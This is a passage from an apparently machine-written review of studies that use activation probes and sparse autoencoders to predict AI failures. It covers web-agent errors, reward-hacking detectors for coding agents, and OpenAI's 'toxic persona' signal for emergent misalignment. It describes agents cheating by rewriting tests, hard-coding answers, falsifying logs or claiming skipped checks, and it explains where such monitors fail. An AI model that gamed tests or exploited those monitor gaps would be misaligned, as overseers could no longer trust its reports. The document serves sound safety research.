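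Researchers may be able to use a readout to compare how often two models cheat even if it is too noisy to identify cheating in a single run. Suppose that cheating runs score half a standard deviation higher than honest ones on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC for single runs is only about 0.64. But if one version of an agent cheats in 10 per cent of runs and another in 30 per cent, their average scores differ by 0.1 standard deviations. With 2,000 runs of each version, this difference is about three times its standard error. A researcher could then tell the versions apart, provided that no other difference between them shifts the scores.

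### Predicting the next step

Web agents sometimes try to use a part of a page that does not exist. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied this error in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on live websites. At each step, the researchers gave the model a list of the actions that the page allowed and counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. It hallucinated 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions in 300 runs.

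A linear probe that read the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues kept each run entirely in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not benefit from seeing other steps of the same run in training. A program can check a finished action against the list without error, so the probe is useful only before the model writes the action. A classifier that read the task and the list might give the same warning, but Aghzal and colleagues did not compare the probe with a predictor that reads only text.

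Changing the activations along the direction of a similar probe corrected 85 per cent of the hallucinated actions but turned 7 per cent of the valid ones into hallucinations. Out of 1,000 actions, hallucinations would fall from 326 to about 96. An action counts as corrected if it is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

When the prompt presented the list as numbered lines instead of JSON, a standard data format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. An SAE did not help explain the errors, because the features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the errors. Aghzal and colleagues did not measure how well SAE features predict hallucination, so the SAE's value as a predictor remains unknown.

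In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the bank Barclays trained probes to predict, before each step of an agent's run, whether the step required a tool, such as a search of financial data, and how risky the tool call would be. They trained the probes on raw activations and on SAE features from two open models, using runs from a dataset published by Nvidia. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with different tools and a different format.

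| Accuracy (%) | Familiar data, raw | Familiar data, SAE | New benchmark, raw | New benchmark, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, Gemma 3 27B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 81.9 | 77.7 |
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 87.6 |
| Risk level, Gemma 3 27B | 96.3 | 88.5 | 52.9 | 43.7 |
| Risk level, GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0 | 90.3 | 52.2 | 46.6 |

Probes on raw activations did better than SAE probes in every comparison on familiar data and in three of the four on the new benchmark. The SAE probes' risk results are also less impressive than they look, because 87 to 89 per cent of the calls in the familiar data were low-risk, and always predicting "low" would have scored within two percentage points of them. The risk labels were based on keywords in the tools' names.

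The labels for tool need record what the dataset's reference answer did at each step, not what the model under test did, so the accuracy figures show how well a probe recognises steps that need a tool. To test the probe on failures, Tatsat and Shater ran GPT-OSS on 760 tasks. The model skipped a necessary tool call at 343 steps, and the SAE probe had indicated that a tool was needed at about 75 per cent of them. In the main test, the same probe recognised 74 per cent of all steps that needed a tool, so it does not seem to detect anything special about the steps where the model fails. The warning of a skipped call comes from comparing the probe's output with the agent's action. A language model that judged from the text whether a tool was needed could supply the same warning, but Tatsat and Shater did not test one.

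The published rates imply that the replay contained about 940 steps that needed no tool. If the probe made errors on them as often as in the main test, it would have given about 200 false warnings along with its 258 correct ones.

Tatsat and Shater accept that raw probes predict better but recommend SAE features because an auditor can inspect them. That benefit seems modest for tool need, where the most predictive features have labels such as "legal and formal language", "numbers and numerical data" and, for Gemma, common words and punctuation. Setting the top ten features to zero reversed the probe's answer at four of ten steps for GPT-OSS, which shows that the probe relies on these features but not that the model does.

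### Finding the step that ruined a run

Developers want to know where a failed run went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can find the faulty step in the written reasoning of two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) on hard mathematics problems.

To obtain ground truth, they divided each failed attempt into steps, restarted the model from many of these steps, usually 8 or 16 times each, and recorded the share $\hat p_t$ of continuations that reached the correct answer. The point of no return, $t^*$, is the first step from which this share stays at or below 0.1 for the rest of the attempt:

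$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} \hat p_{t'}, \qquad t^* = \min\{t : V^*_t \le 0.1\}$$

If the shares at steps 0 to 5 are 5/8, 4/8, 0, 3/8, 0 and 0, the point of no return is step 4. Step 2 does not qualify, because the model could still reach the answer from step 3. Some attempts are hopeless from step 0, and others remain recoverable to the end even though the model gives a wrong answer, so searching for a decisive step makes sense only for attempts that become hopeless partway through.

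The baseline was a rule that uses only the length of the attempt and always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. With a fraction of 0.7, it would pick step 14 in an attempt with steps numbered 0 to 20. The rule does well because points of no return come late, at a median of 70 per cent of the way through for the smaller model and 75 per cent for the larger one.

On 2,289 new attempts by the smaller model, a probe trained to locate the decisive step came within two steps of it 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.9 per cent for the length rule. The probe scored lower than the rule in all ten training runs. For the larger model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe. It scored 42.9 or 40.5 per cent, depending on its inputs, compared with 50.3 per cent for the rule.

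Despite these results, the activations may still contain useful information. Averaging five of the pointing probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups. The labels were also noisy. When Subhnil and colleagues labelled 815 attempts twice with different numbers of restarts, 84 were assigned a different kind of failure the second time. For about half of all attempts, the activation stored for the last step came from an earlier step.

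A developer with the resources to restart the model can do better by searching for the point of no return. A search that checked an average of 6.6 points per attempt came within two steps of it in 80.4 per cent of cases. This figure overstates the search's accuracy, because the search used the same restarts that defined the correct answer.

Probes did much better against prompting in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The study used Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, labelled with the earliest step responsible for each failure. A language model read each transcript, and a linear probe scored the model's activation at the end of every step. The step with the highest score was the predicted source of the failure.

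| Method | Short transcripts (%) | Long transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, best of three prompting methods | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompting | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompting | 46.0 | 39.3 |

The short transcripts have 9 steps on average and the long ones 29. For all seven small models, the probe did better than prompting the same model on both sets. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that they do not express in their answers. But the probe still missed more than half of the decisive steps, and it was no better than prompting a leading model. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long transcripts. If so, the gap between 47.6% and 52.4% is three transcripts and may be due to chance.

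The probes also had an advantage over the prompted models because they were trained on transcripts with the decisive step marked. They could have learned where errors usually fall, as the length rule did in the mathematics study, and Zheng and colleagues do not report a baseline that uses only position. A probe on a model with just half a billion parameters still reached 36.5 per cent accuracy on the short transcripts, so simple cues may account for part of the result.

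The activations in this study come from the model that reads the transcript, not from the agents that failed. A company could therefore use the method on agents whose activations it cannot access. But the result is not evidence that an agent's own activations reveal its mistakes.

### Predicting how a run ends

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to predict whether an attempt's final answer was correct. Their text baseline used eleven simple properties of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or changed course. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while the probe reached 0.81 for both. The probe fell short of the 0.05 gain that the researchers had decided to require before evaluating the probes. However, adding its score to the text properties reliably improved the prediction.

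The probe was also much better at catching some failures than others. With a cutoff of 0.5, it judged as correct 81 per cent of the larger model's failed attempts that had become hopeless partway through, but only 47 per cent of those that were still recoverable at the end. Another probe, which read the same activations but used different labels and a different training method, showed the opposite pattern, so the activations alone do not determine which failures a probe will miss.

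One readout in the study did reach the required margin. It used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the network's MLP steps with sparse features. From one failed attempt, it predicted whether the problem was beyond the model from the start or the attempt had gone wrong partway. It beat the best baseline that did not use activations by 0.055 for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller, and it also beat raw activations. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that part of its advantage over raw activations comes from the number of features, which was 40 to 64 times the length of an activation, but they did not test an equally large set of random features.

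### A robot arm and its tasks

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, the model attempted ten household tasks 50 times each and succeeded in 51.6 per cent of the 500 attempts. Classifiers then predicted the outcome of each attempt from the model's recent activations. On 95 held-out attempts, classifiers using SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.81, and those using raw activations reached 0.80.

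A warning is of little use once the robot can no longer recover. Rogers and colleagues therefore defined a point of no return in nearly the same way as the mathematics study, by restoring the simulator at many moments and letting the robot continue four times from each. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for SAE features and 0.65 for raw activations, with 95 per cent intervals (0.62 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.74) that overlap too much to show that the SAE was better. The choice of threshold had a large effect:

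| Alarm threshold | Failures with an alarm in time (%) | Successful runs with an alarm (%) | Median warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 64 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 25 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 14 | 70 |

Of the 30 runs that most strongly activated SAE feature 480, 29 failed. Task difficulty could explain part of this. In one task, the robot managed to put both moka pots on the stove in only 12 per cent of attempts, so a feature that merely recognised this task would have about 26 failures among its top 30 runs. Three other features also had 29 failures out of 30, but each feature's top runs came from a single task. Feature 480's top runs span four tasks, which makes task difficulty a less convincing explanation. However, the researchers chose it from 2,048 features because of its record on these runs, so it needs to be tested on new ones. The 29 failed runs are also only 12 per cent of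 all failures.

Rogers and colleagues also used a weak baseline for the classifiers, comparing their accuracy with that of always predicting the more common outcome at that moment. A better baseline would predict the outcome from the task the robot was attempting. Given the success rates they list for each task, this baseline would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs. The classifiers reached 0.68 during the first 80 steps, so at that stage they may have detected little more than the task. Later in a run, elapsed time also helps predict the outcome, because successful runs end sooner.

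Feature 480 tends to activate strongly when the arm hovers almost motionless near the object it should pick up. Someone watching the camera images could see this too, so a fair test of uplift would include a predictor that uses the images.

### Reward hacking and text-only detectors

Reward hacking by coding agents is the failure closest to the cheating example. Goodfire studied it in full runs of three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It reports that probes based on the models' internal direction for cheating detect reward hacking well, generalise far beyond the synthetic code examples used to find that direction, and catch cases that a language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning.

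To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes computer makers who design processors to do well on a speed test, and another describes an image-conversion program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither is about an agent's test files, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a coding habit. It also responds to descriptions of cheating by others, which could cause false alarms in long runs.

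Catching cases that another monitor misses is limited evidence that a probe is useful, because flagging half of all runs at random would also catch about half of those cases. A better test would add the probe to the first monitor and measure whether the pair detects more cheating at the same false alarm rate. Measuring false alarms requires honest runs, which are particularly important here because cheating was so common in some settings that flagging every run would nearly always have been right. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

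Detectors that don't use activations can be very good at catching reward hacking. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network on the records of agents' runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.947, close to the 0.951 of a language model acting as judge. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the network caught 83 per cent of reward hacking and the judge caught 71 per cent. The network cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run as the judge, so activation probes are not the only cheap detectors. It relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, and could become less accurate if agents wrote down less of it. Belenky and colleagues used different runs from Goodfire's, so we cannot tell from the figures which detector is better.

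Simple checks of a model's output may be enough to detect obvious cheating. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a very small model that learned to exploit a planted bug in an arithmetic checker. Probes detected the exploit almost perfectly, but so did simple output checks such as string matching. The model learned only crude exploits, so it is still unclear whether probes would have an advantage on subtle ones. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* examines agents in a household game and a simulated shop, both with exploitable rewards. It combines activation scores with information about the agent's situation and uncertainty, and concludes that mitigation cannot rely on activations alone.

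### Detecting a badly trained model

In the best-known success, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) predicted the behaviour of whole models. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Many of these models became emergently misaligned, and the researchers looked for an internal sign of the change.

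The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the 2.1 million features of an SAE by how much their average activation had risen. From the top 1,000, they selected ten that increased misalignment when added to the original model's activations and reduced it when subtracted from those of the misaligned models. In ordinary text, the strongest of the ten, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The change in this feature's activation alone separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. The comparison included the nine models they had used to rank the features, although they say that one misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features.

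In models trained on mixtures of good and bad data, activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0 per cent. The score rose above zero only when bad examples reached 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code.

Wang and colleagues describe this as an early warning, but "early" refers to the amount of bad data, not time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and nobody tracked a single model from warning to misbehaviour. A model trained on 5 per cent bad data may be harmless, which would make an alarm about it false. Or it may misbehave too rarely for the 44 prompts to reveal it, or only in situations they don't cover. Zero misaligned answers out of 440, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.7 per cent. Sampling many more answers or using a broader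 test would help distinguish these explanations. Undetected misbehaviour is plausible, since the EMERGE benchmark found harmful changes that the usual questions had missed.

The same study provides some support for this. Wang and colleagues trained another model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0 per cent on their main misalignment test, but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model.

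Wang and colleagues list several reasons why their task was easier than a realistic audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it at will and had a grader that recognised it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the change they sought was likely to be among the largest inside the model. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. An auditor could in principle find it that way before anyone had seen the misbehaviour, but would then have to recognise which of the 100 features mattered, a step for which the researchers used the known misbehaviour.

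### What separates the favourable results

| Study | Unit | Strongest comparison without activations | New kind of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghzal and colleagues | Step | None | No, only a new list format |
| Tatsat and Shater | Step | None | No, only a new benchmark |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Step and run | Text classifier and length rule | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Step, after the failure | Prompted leading models | No |
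| Rogers and colleagues | Run | Most common outcome | No |
| Goodfire | Run | Model that reads the written reasoning | No, but new settings |
| Wang and colleagues | Model | Graded answers to 44 prompts | Yes, one |

All seven studies looked for a type of failure that researchers had already described, so knowing the type in advance cannot explain why some studies went better than others. Having labelled examples from the setting where the method is used does not explain it either. The mathematics and tool-use probes were trained on labelled cases much like their test cases, while Goodfire's direction came from synthetic code and OpenAI's SAE from ordinary text. Plentiful labels can even make an SAE look worse, because they also improve the probe on raw activations that it is compared with.

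The strength of the baseline explains more of the difference in how these results are judged. The web-agent, mathematics and robot studies all report an AUROC of about 0.8. This counts as a weak result in the mathematics study because a classifier using eleven simple properties of the text did almost as well. It counts as a success in the robot study, but the baseline there was to always predict the most common outcome. If Rogers and colleagues had used task difficulty as a baseline, their result might have been mixed. Likewise, the probe for failed agent runs, which uses a 7-billion-parameter model, looks excellent compared with prompting the same model but ordinary compared with prompting a leading one.

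How useful a readout is also depends on when it comes. A program can check a web agent's finished action, so a probe that warns a few words earlier adds little. With a robot, the warning has to come while the failure can still be prevented. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model cannot yet see most of what the model will do, so even a modest internal signal could be valuable. OpenAI's method also had the advantage of comparing two models on the same prompts, which largely cancels out the differences in subject matter that can distort a readout of agent runs.

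Of the three favourable studies, only OpenAI's tested its readout on a different failure. That test was a single reward-hacking experiment, with no alarm threshold fixed in advance. Goodfire moved from synthetic examples to three agent benchmarks, which is a demanding test of distribution shift, but the failure was still reward hacking. Rogers and colleagues tested new runs of the same ten tasks.

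The cheating study can include a test of this kind with little extra work. The researcher could train her readout on runs in which the agent rewrote the tests and evaluate it on runs in which the agent hard-coded the answers, then do the reverse. She should train a text classifier on the same runs each time, since it may also fail on the unfamiliar kind of cheating. If the readout loses less accuracy than the classifier, it would add value where the company has no labels. Both kinds of failure involve cheating on tests, so she should also include one that involves different files and vocabulary, such as an agent claiming to have run a check it skipped.

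## Finding out why an accurate readout did not predict behaviour

Suppose the researcher's readout recognises cheating in labelled text but does not predict which of the 500 repair runs involve it. She has rechecked her record of the runs and ruled out errors in the recorded outcomes. Six explanations remain, and they require different fixes. For example, retraining an SAE helps if its dictionary lacks a feature for cheating, but wastes money if the agent never uses the information in that feature.

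### The model does not use the information

As the SAE scores in *Pando* showed, a readout can respond to a subject that has no effect on what the model does next. Researchers can test for this as they did with BERT, by removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring behaviour:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length one.

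Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether Gemma 2 9B uses the direction found by a truth probe. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer falsely, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing its direction at one layer changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the model uses that direction, although most answers stayed the same.

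They also tested which of 16,384 SAE features account for the effect. They ranked the features by how closely their directions $d_i$ align with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and again by a gradient-based estimate of each feature's influence on the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and measured how much the answers and the probe's score changed.

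| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Alignment is a poor way to select features because it ignores how active they are. A feature with strength $f_i$ adds $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the probe's score, so a well-aligned feature that is rarely active adds almost nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by this contribution, they recovered nearly all of the effect of the probe's direction.

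The paper's title therefore overstates what its main experiment shows. The probe's direction did affect behaviour, and the mistake was to use the probe's weights to identify the important features. The contrast also shrank when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Features high in both rankings then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for features that ranked high only on alignment. With another kind of probe, logistic regression, changing a training setting left accuracy almost unchanged but replaced most of the 30 most heavily weighted features, so an explanation based on those features would depend on an arbitrary choice of setting.

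The researcher can remove her probe's direction while the agent works and count how often it cheats. As controls, she should remove random directions and check that the agent can still write working code. Tiwari and colleagues made a similar check, confirming that every altered answer was still "True" or "False". She should also check which way the behaviour changes. In one of their tests, 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell, so the intervention had not made the model honest.

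If removing the information has no effect, the agent may not use it. This would explain the failed forecast, but forecasts based on unused information do not always fail, because Li and colleagues found attention heads that predicted a rule without carrying it out.

### Compensation can hide an effect

Removing a direction may also have no effect because other parts of the network compensate. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When researchers disable them, backup heads partly take over the copying, and other heads that normally lower the name's score lower it less.

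*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several sources of such self-repair. In DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, whole layers compensate for one another. Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size and so enlarges whatever remains after a removal. The paper argues that some apparent repair comes from opposing components already at work in the intact model, rather than from a response to damage. Suppose a main component adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight, whose strength depends on the main component, subtracts 4. Removing the main component also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. A researcher would see 4 points of "repair" even though no backup had become active.

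Removing part of a model can strengthen backup components and weaken suppression at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took the small model Pythia-410M and removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup heads contributed more, and the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect.

To find backups, researchers can remove the main components and then measure the importance of the others again. Let $b(S)$ be the model's score on the task after removing the set $S$, and let $P$ be the main components. The growth in the importance of component $j$ is

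$$g_j = \big[b(P) - b(P \cup \{j\})\big] - \big[b(\varnothing) - b(\{j\})\big].$$

If removing a head lowers the score by 0.1 points in the intact model and by 1.5 points once the name movers are gone, its growth is 1.4 points. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this measure on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three main name movers, eight of which were known backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.60, while ranking them by growth raised this to 0.94. The test used a circuit that researchers had already mapped in detail, and backups in a large agent may be harder to separate from other heads.

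In the cheating study, the researcher can first remove the direction at every layer and token instead of just one. If the cheating rate still does not change, she can train a new probe on the altered activations. If that probe detects cheating, the information is still present in another form, and she should remove that form too before concluding that the agent does not use the information.

### The same feature has different effects in different contexts

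A feature's strength helps predict behaviour only if greater strength pushes behaviour in the same direction in most situations. If a feature for "the tests are wrong" leads an agent to rewrite the tests in some projects and report the problem in others, it can affect what the agent does in every run and still have no overall correlation with cheating.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this kind of variation with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They take up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active. In each one, they run the model on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, once with the feature and once without it, and record the change $\Delta$ in the scores of all possible next tokens. Using the reconstruction both times keeps the SAE's own errors out of the comparison. They then average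 the cosine between the changes in every pair of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

The result is 1 if removing the feature always has an effect in the same direction, even if its size varies. It is close to 0 if the effects are unrelated, or if half point one way and half the opposite way. Further tests distinguish these cases and look for effects that vary within a few dimensions.

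The researchers applied the method to three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One group of features was active in nearly all prompts of a task that depends on the prompt itself, such as copying a word from earlier in the text or applying an invented rule. Of 239 such features, only three had effects in a single consistent direction, and three more had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of these patterns.

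These features were still important, since removing nine of them together lowered accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine equally active features chosen at random left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Features for facts, such as the country a city is in, had more orderly effects. Between 14 and 36 per cent of those with enough data varied in a structured way, depending on the SAE, but only 25 out of 10,632 had a single direction.

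Because the measure covers every token in the vocabulary, it may overstate how much the inconsistency matters for a forecast. A feature that helps the model copy will make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Its effects on tokens differ, but its effect on behaviour is the same, since each time it helps the model copy the right word. The researcher should therefore measure the feature's effect on cheating directly. She can remove or strengthen the feature in several kinds of project and compare how the cheating rate changes. If the same intervention raises the rate in some projects and lowers it in others, she needs to add information about the context to the predictor.

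### The feature tracks wording

A readout can also predict failures for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for SAE features that distinguish GPT-2 small's mistakes on the "John and Mary" task from its correct answers. The model got 239 of 300 prompts right, and 146 features differed significantly between the two groups. The strongest feature, which had an automatic label about cryptographic keys, had an average activation of 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes.

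The feature was active only on the 45 prompts in which one person gives the other "the keys". The model failed 42 of those (93 per cent) and only 7.5 per cent of the others, and the feature alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.84. Searching the prompts for the word "keys" would have given the same figure, because the word occurs in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. The result therefore does not show that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names, as one might infer from the feature's label.

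Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ran three checks. Removing the feature did not repair the answers: the number correct on the "keys" prompts fell from three to two. A classifier on raw activations predicted failure as well as one on the best 100 SAE features (0.929 against 0.927). When they generated new sets of prompts, the "keys" prompts failed 75 to 93 per cent of the time in all five sets, but this feature was the strongest in only one. The word therefore did affect failure, but the checks did not support explaining the effect by one feature. The failed repair does not rule out a cause spread over several features or located in an earlier layer.

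The simplest check for this problem is to compare cases with the same wording. The researcher can group her runs by project or by the words they contain, and calculate the AUROC within each group. If the AUROC drops to about 0.5, the readout was distinguishing projects rather than honest and dishonest runs. When the "keys" prompts were left out, only 5 features still differed significantly between failures and successes. The researcher can also reword the task without changing its content, since a new list format alone weakened the probe for web-agent errors.

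### The SAE has no suitable feature

SAEs often lack features for rare concepts, and which concepts are rare depends on the training text. Lee and colleagues' example of a refusal feature that did not carry over to web text comes from *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024). That study varied the SAE's training text rather than testing an existing feature on new text.

The researchers trained two SAEs of the same size on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. They trained the web SAE on general text, mostly from the web, and the chat SAE on conversations with chatbots. They also calculated a refusal direction, the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. On chat text, the web SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE explained 81 per cent. The two differed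 much more on refusal. A single feature from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 features from the web SAE.

The closest feature in the web SAE seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words such as "bomb". The one in the chat SAE was active mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refused. Removing the chat SAE's feature from the model also prevented refusals more effectively on 100 harmful instructions. An SAE trained on chat text and activations from the model before its chat training represented refusal better than one trained on web text and activations from the chat model, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination, so they could not measure how much of the difference was due to chance.

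The features an SAE learns can depend heavily on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features when nothing but their starting weights differed. A cheating feature missing from one SAE might therefore appear in another trained on the same text.

A sign that an SAE is missing a feature is that a linear probe on raw activations succeeds where the SAE features fail. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues found such a gap in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) when they examined how Gemma 2 represents whether a question is answerable. If the researcher sees the same gap, she can train one new SAE on agent logs and another on the original text with a new random seed. If only the SAE trained on logs predicts cheating, the training text was probably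 the problem. Retraining may not be enough, since Google DeepMind's team closed only part of the gap on harmful requests when it trained its SAEs further on chat data.

### The behaviour depends on a combination

An agent might cheat only when a task looks impossible and nobody seems likely to check the result. A readout could accurately detect either condition alone and still predict cheating poorly, so the researcher would need a predictor that combines the two. Combinations are also harder for linear readouts because models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions.

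Take three concepts: cheating ($z_1$), test files ($z_2$) and log files ($z_3$). Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are present at once. The model stores them in an activation with only two numbers:

$$y_1 = z_1 - z_2 - z_3, \qquad y_2 = z_2 - z_3$$

The probe is meant to detect cheating with a strength above 0.5. In its training data, cheating occurs only with test files, and log files occur only in honest text. The rule $y_1 + y_2 > 0.5$ makes no errors on this data, because the sum equals $z_1$ when there are no log files and is never positive in the honest text.

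Now suppose the agent cheats by falsifying a log, with $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$. The activation is $(0.3, -0.6)$ and the sum is −0.3, so the probe misses the cheating. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, the probe catches only one in eight such cases. The activation still contains enough information to detect cheating, since the rule $y_1 + |y_2| > 0.5$ is correct for every combination. But the rule's boundary has a corner, and no straight line can replace it, because the points $(-0.2, 0.8)$ and $(-0.2, -0.8)$ both represent cheating with a strength of 0.6, while the point halfway between them, $(-0.2, 0)$, represents honest text about tests and logs.

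Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this problem in simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, testing on combinations of concepts withheld from training. One method ran a separate search on each activation for the few concepts that best explained it. With the true concept directions, this method was about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations. When it had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe with many more concepts. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the separate search did not help, because the directions in the SAE's dictionary were wrong.

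Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimate from theory how serious the problem is in real models. If 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one about 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions. The 920 and 20,000 figures assume that unknown constants in the theory equal one, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the separate search averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, the linear probe 95.6 and the SAE 94.6. But those tasks did not withhold any combinations, and no public benchmark for natural text does. The failure on new combinations is therefore well established in simulation but not yet in language models.

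A researcher can test whether a probe fails on combinations missing from its training data by deliberately leaving one out, such as cheating that involves log files. If the probe fails on that combination, she can then add some examples of it and train both a linear probe and a small neural network. If the new linear probe succeeds on it, the first probe had learned a shortcut from the original data. If only the network succeeds, the boundary is probably not linear in the activations.

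### Concepts interfere with each other

When concepts share dimensions, their directions overlap, and one concept can distort a probe's reading of another. If a cheating probe's weight vector has length one and a cosine of 0.2 with the direction for error messages, an error-message signal of strength 10 adds 2 to the probe's total. This raises the estimated probability of cheating from 12 to 50 per cent without any change in cheating.

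The same overlap might confuse the model itself, in which case it could be a way to predict errors. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this on questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only cases in which the model could answer both parts separately ("author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell"). From the activations for the separate parts, they calculated an interference score:

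$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_i \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the directions for the concepts involved. With two concepts, the score is half the absolute cosine between their directions. The score can be computed without running the model on the combined question, so it is a forecast.

Llama 3.2 3B failed 78.4 per cent of the combined questions. The researchers evaluated the forecast by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of real failures among the flagged cases as the threshold varies. A random ranking would score 0.784, and ranking by interference scored 0.873. They also asked questions in ten languages other than English, to combine facts with languages. The gain over a random ranking was smallest for Korean, at 0.059, and largest for Dutch, at 0.200.

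The forecast is informative but far from precise. On the two-fact questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was only −0.21. Activations cluster by type of question, and the forecast also depends on subtracting each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the score fell to 0.778, slightly worse than a random ranking. The researchers identified the clusters by inspecting plots, which leaves room for judgement.

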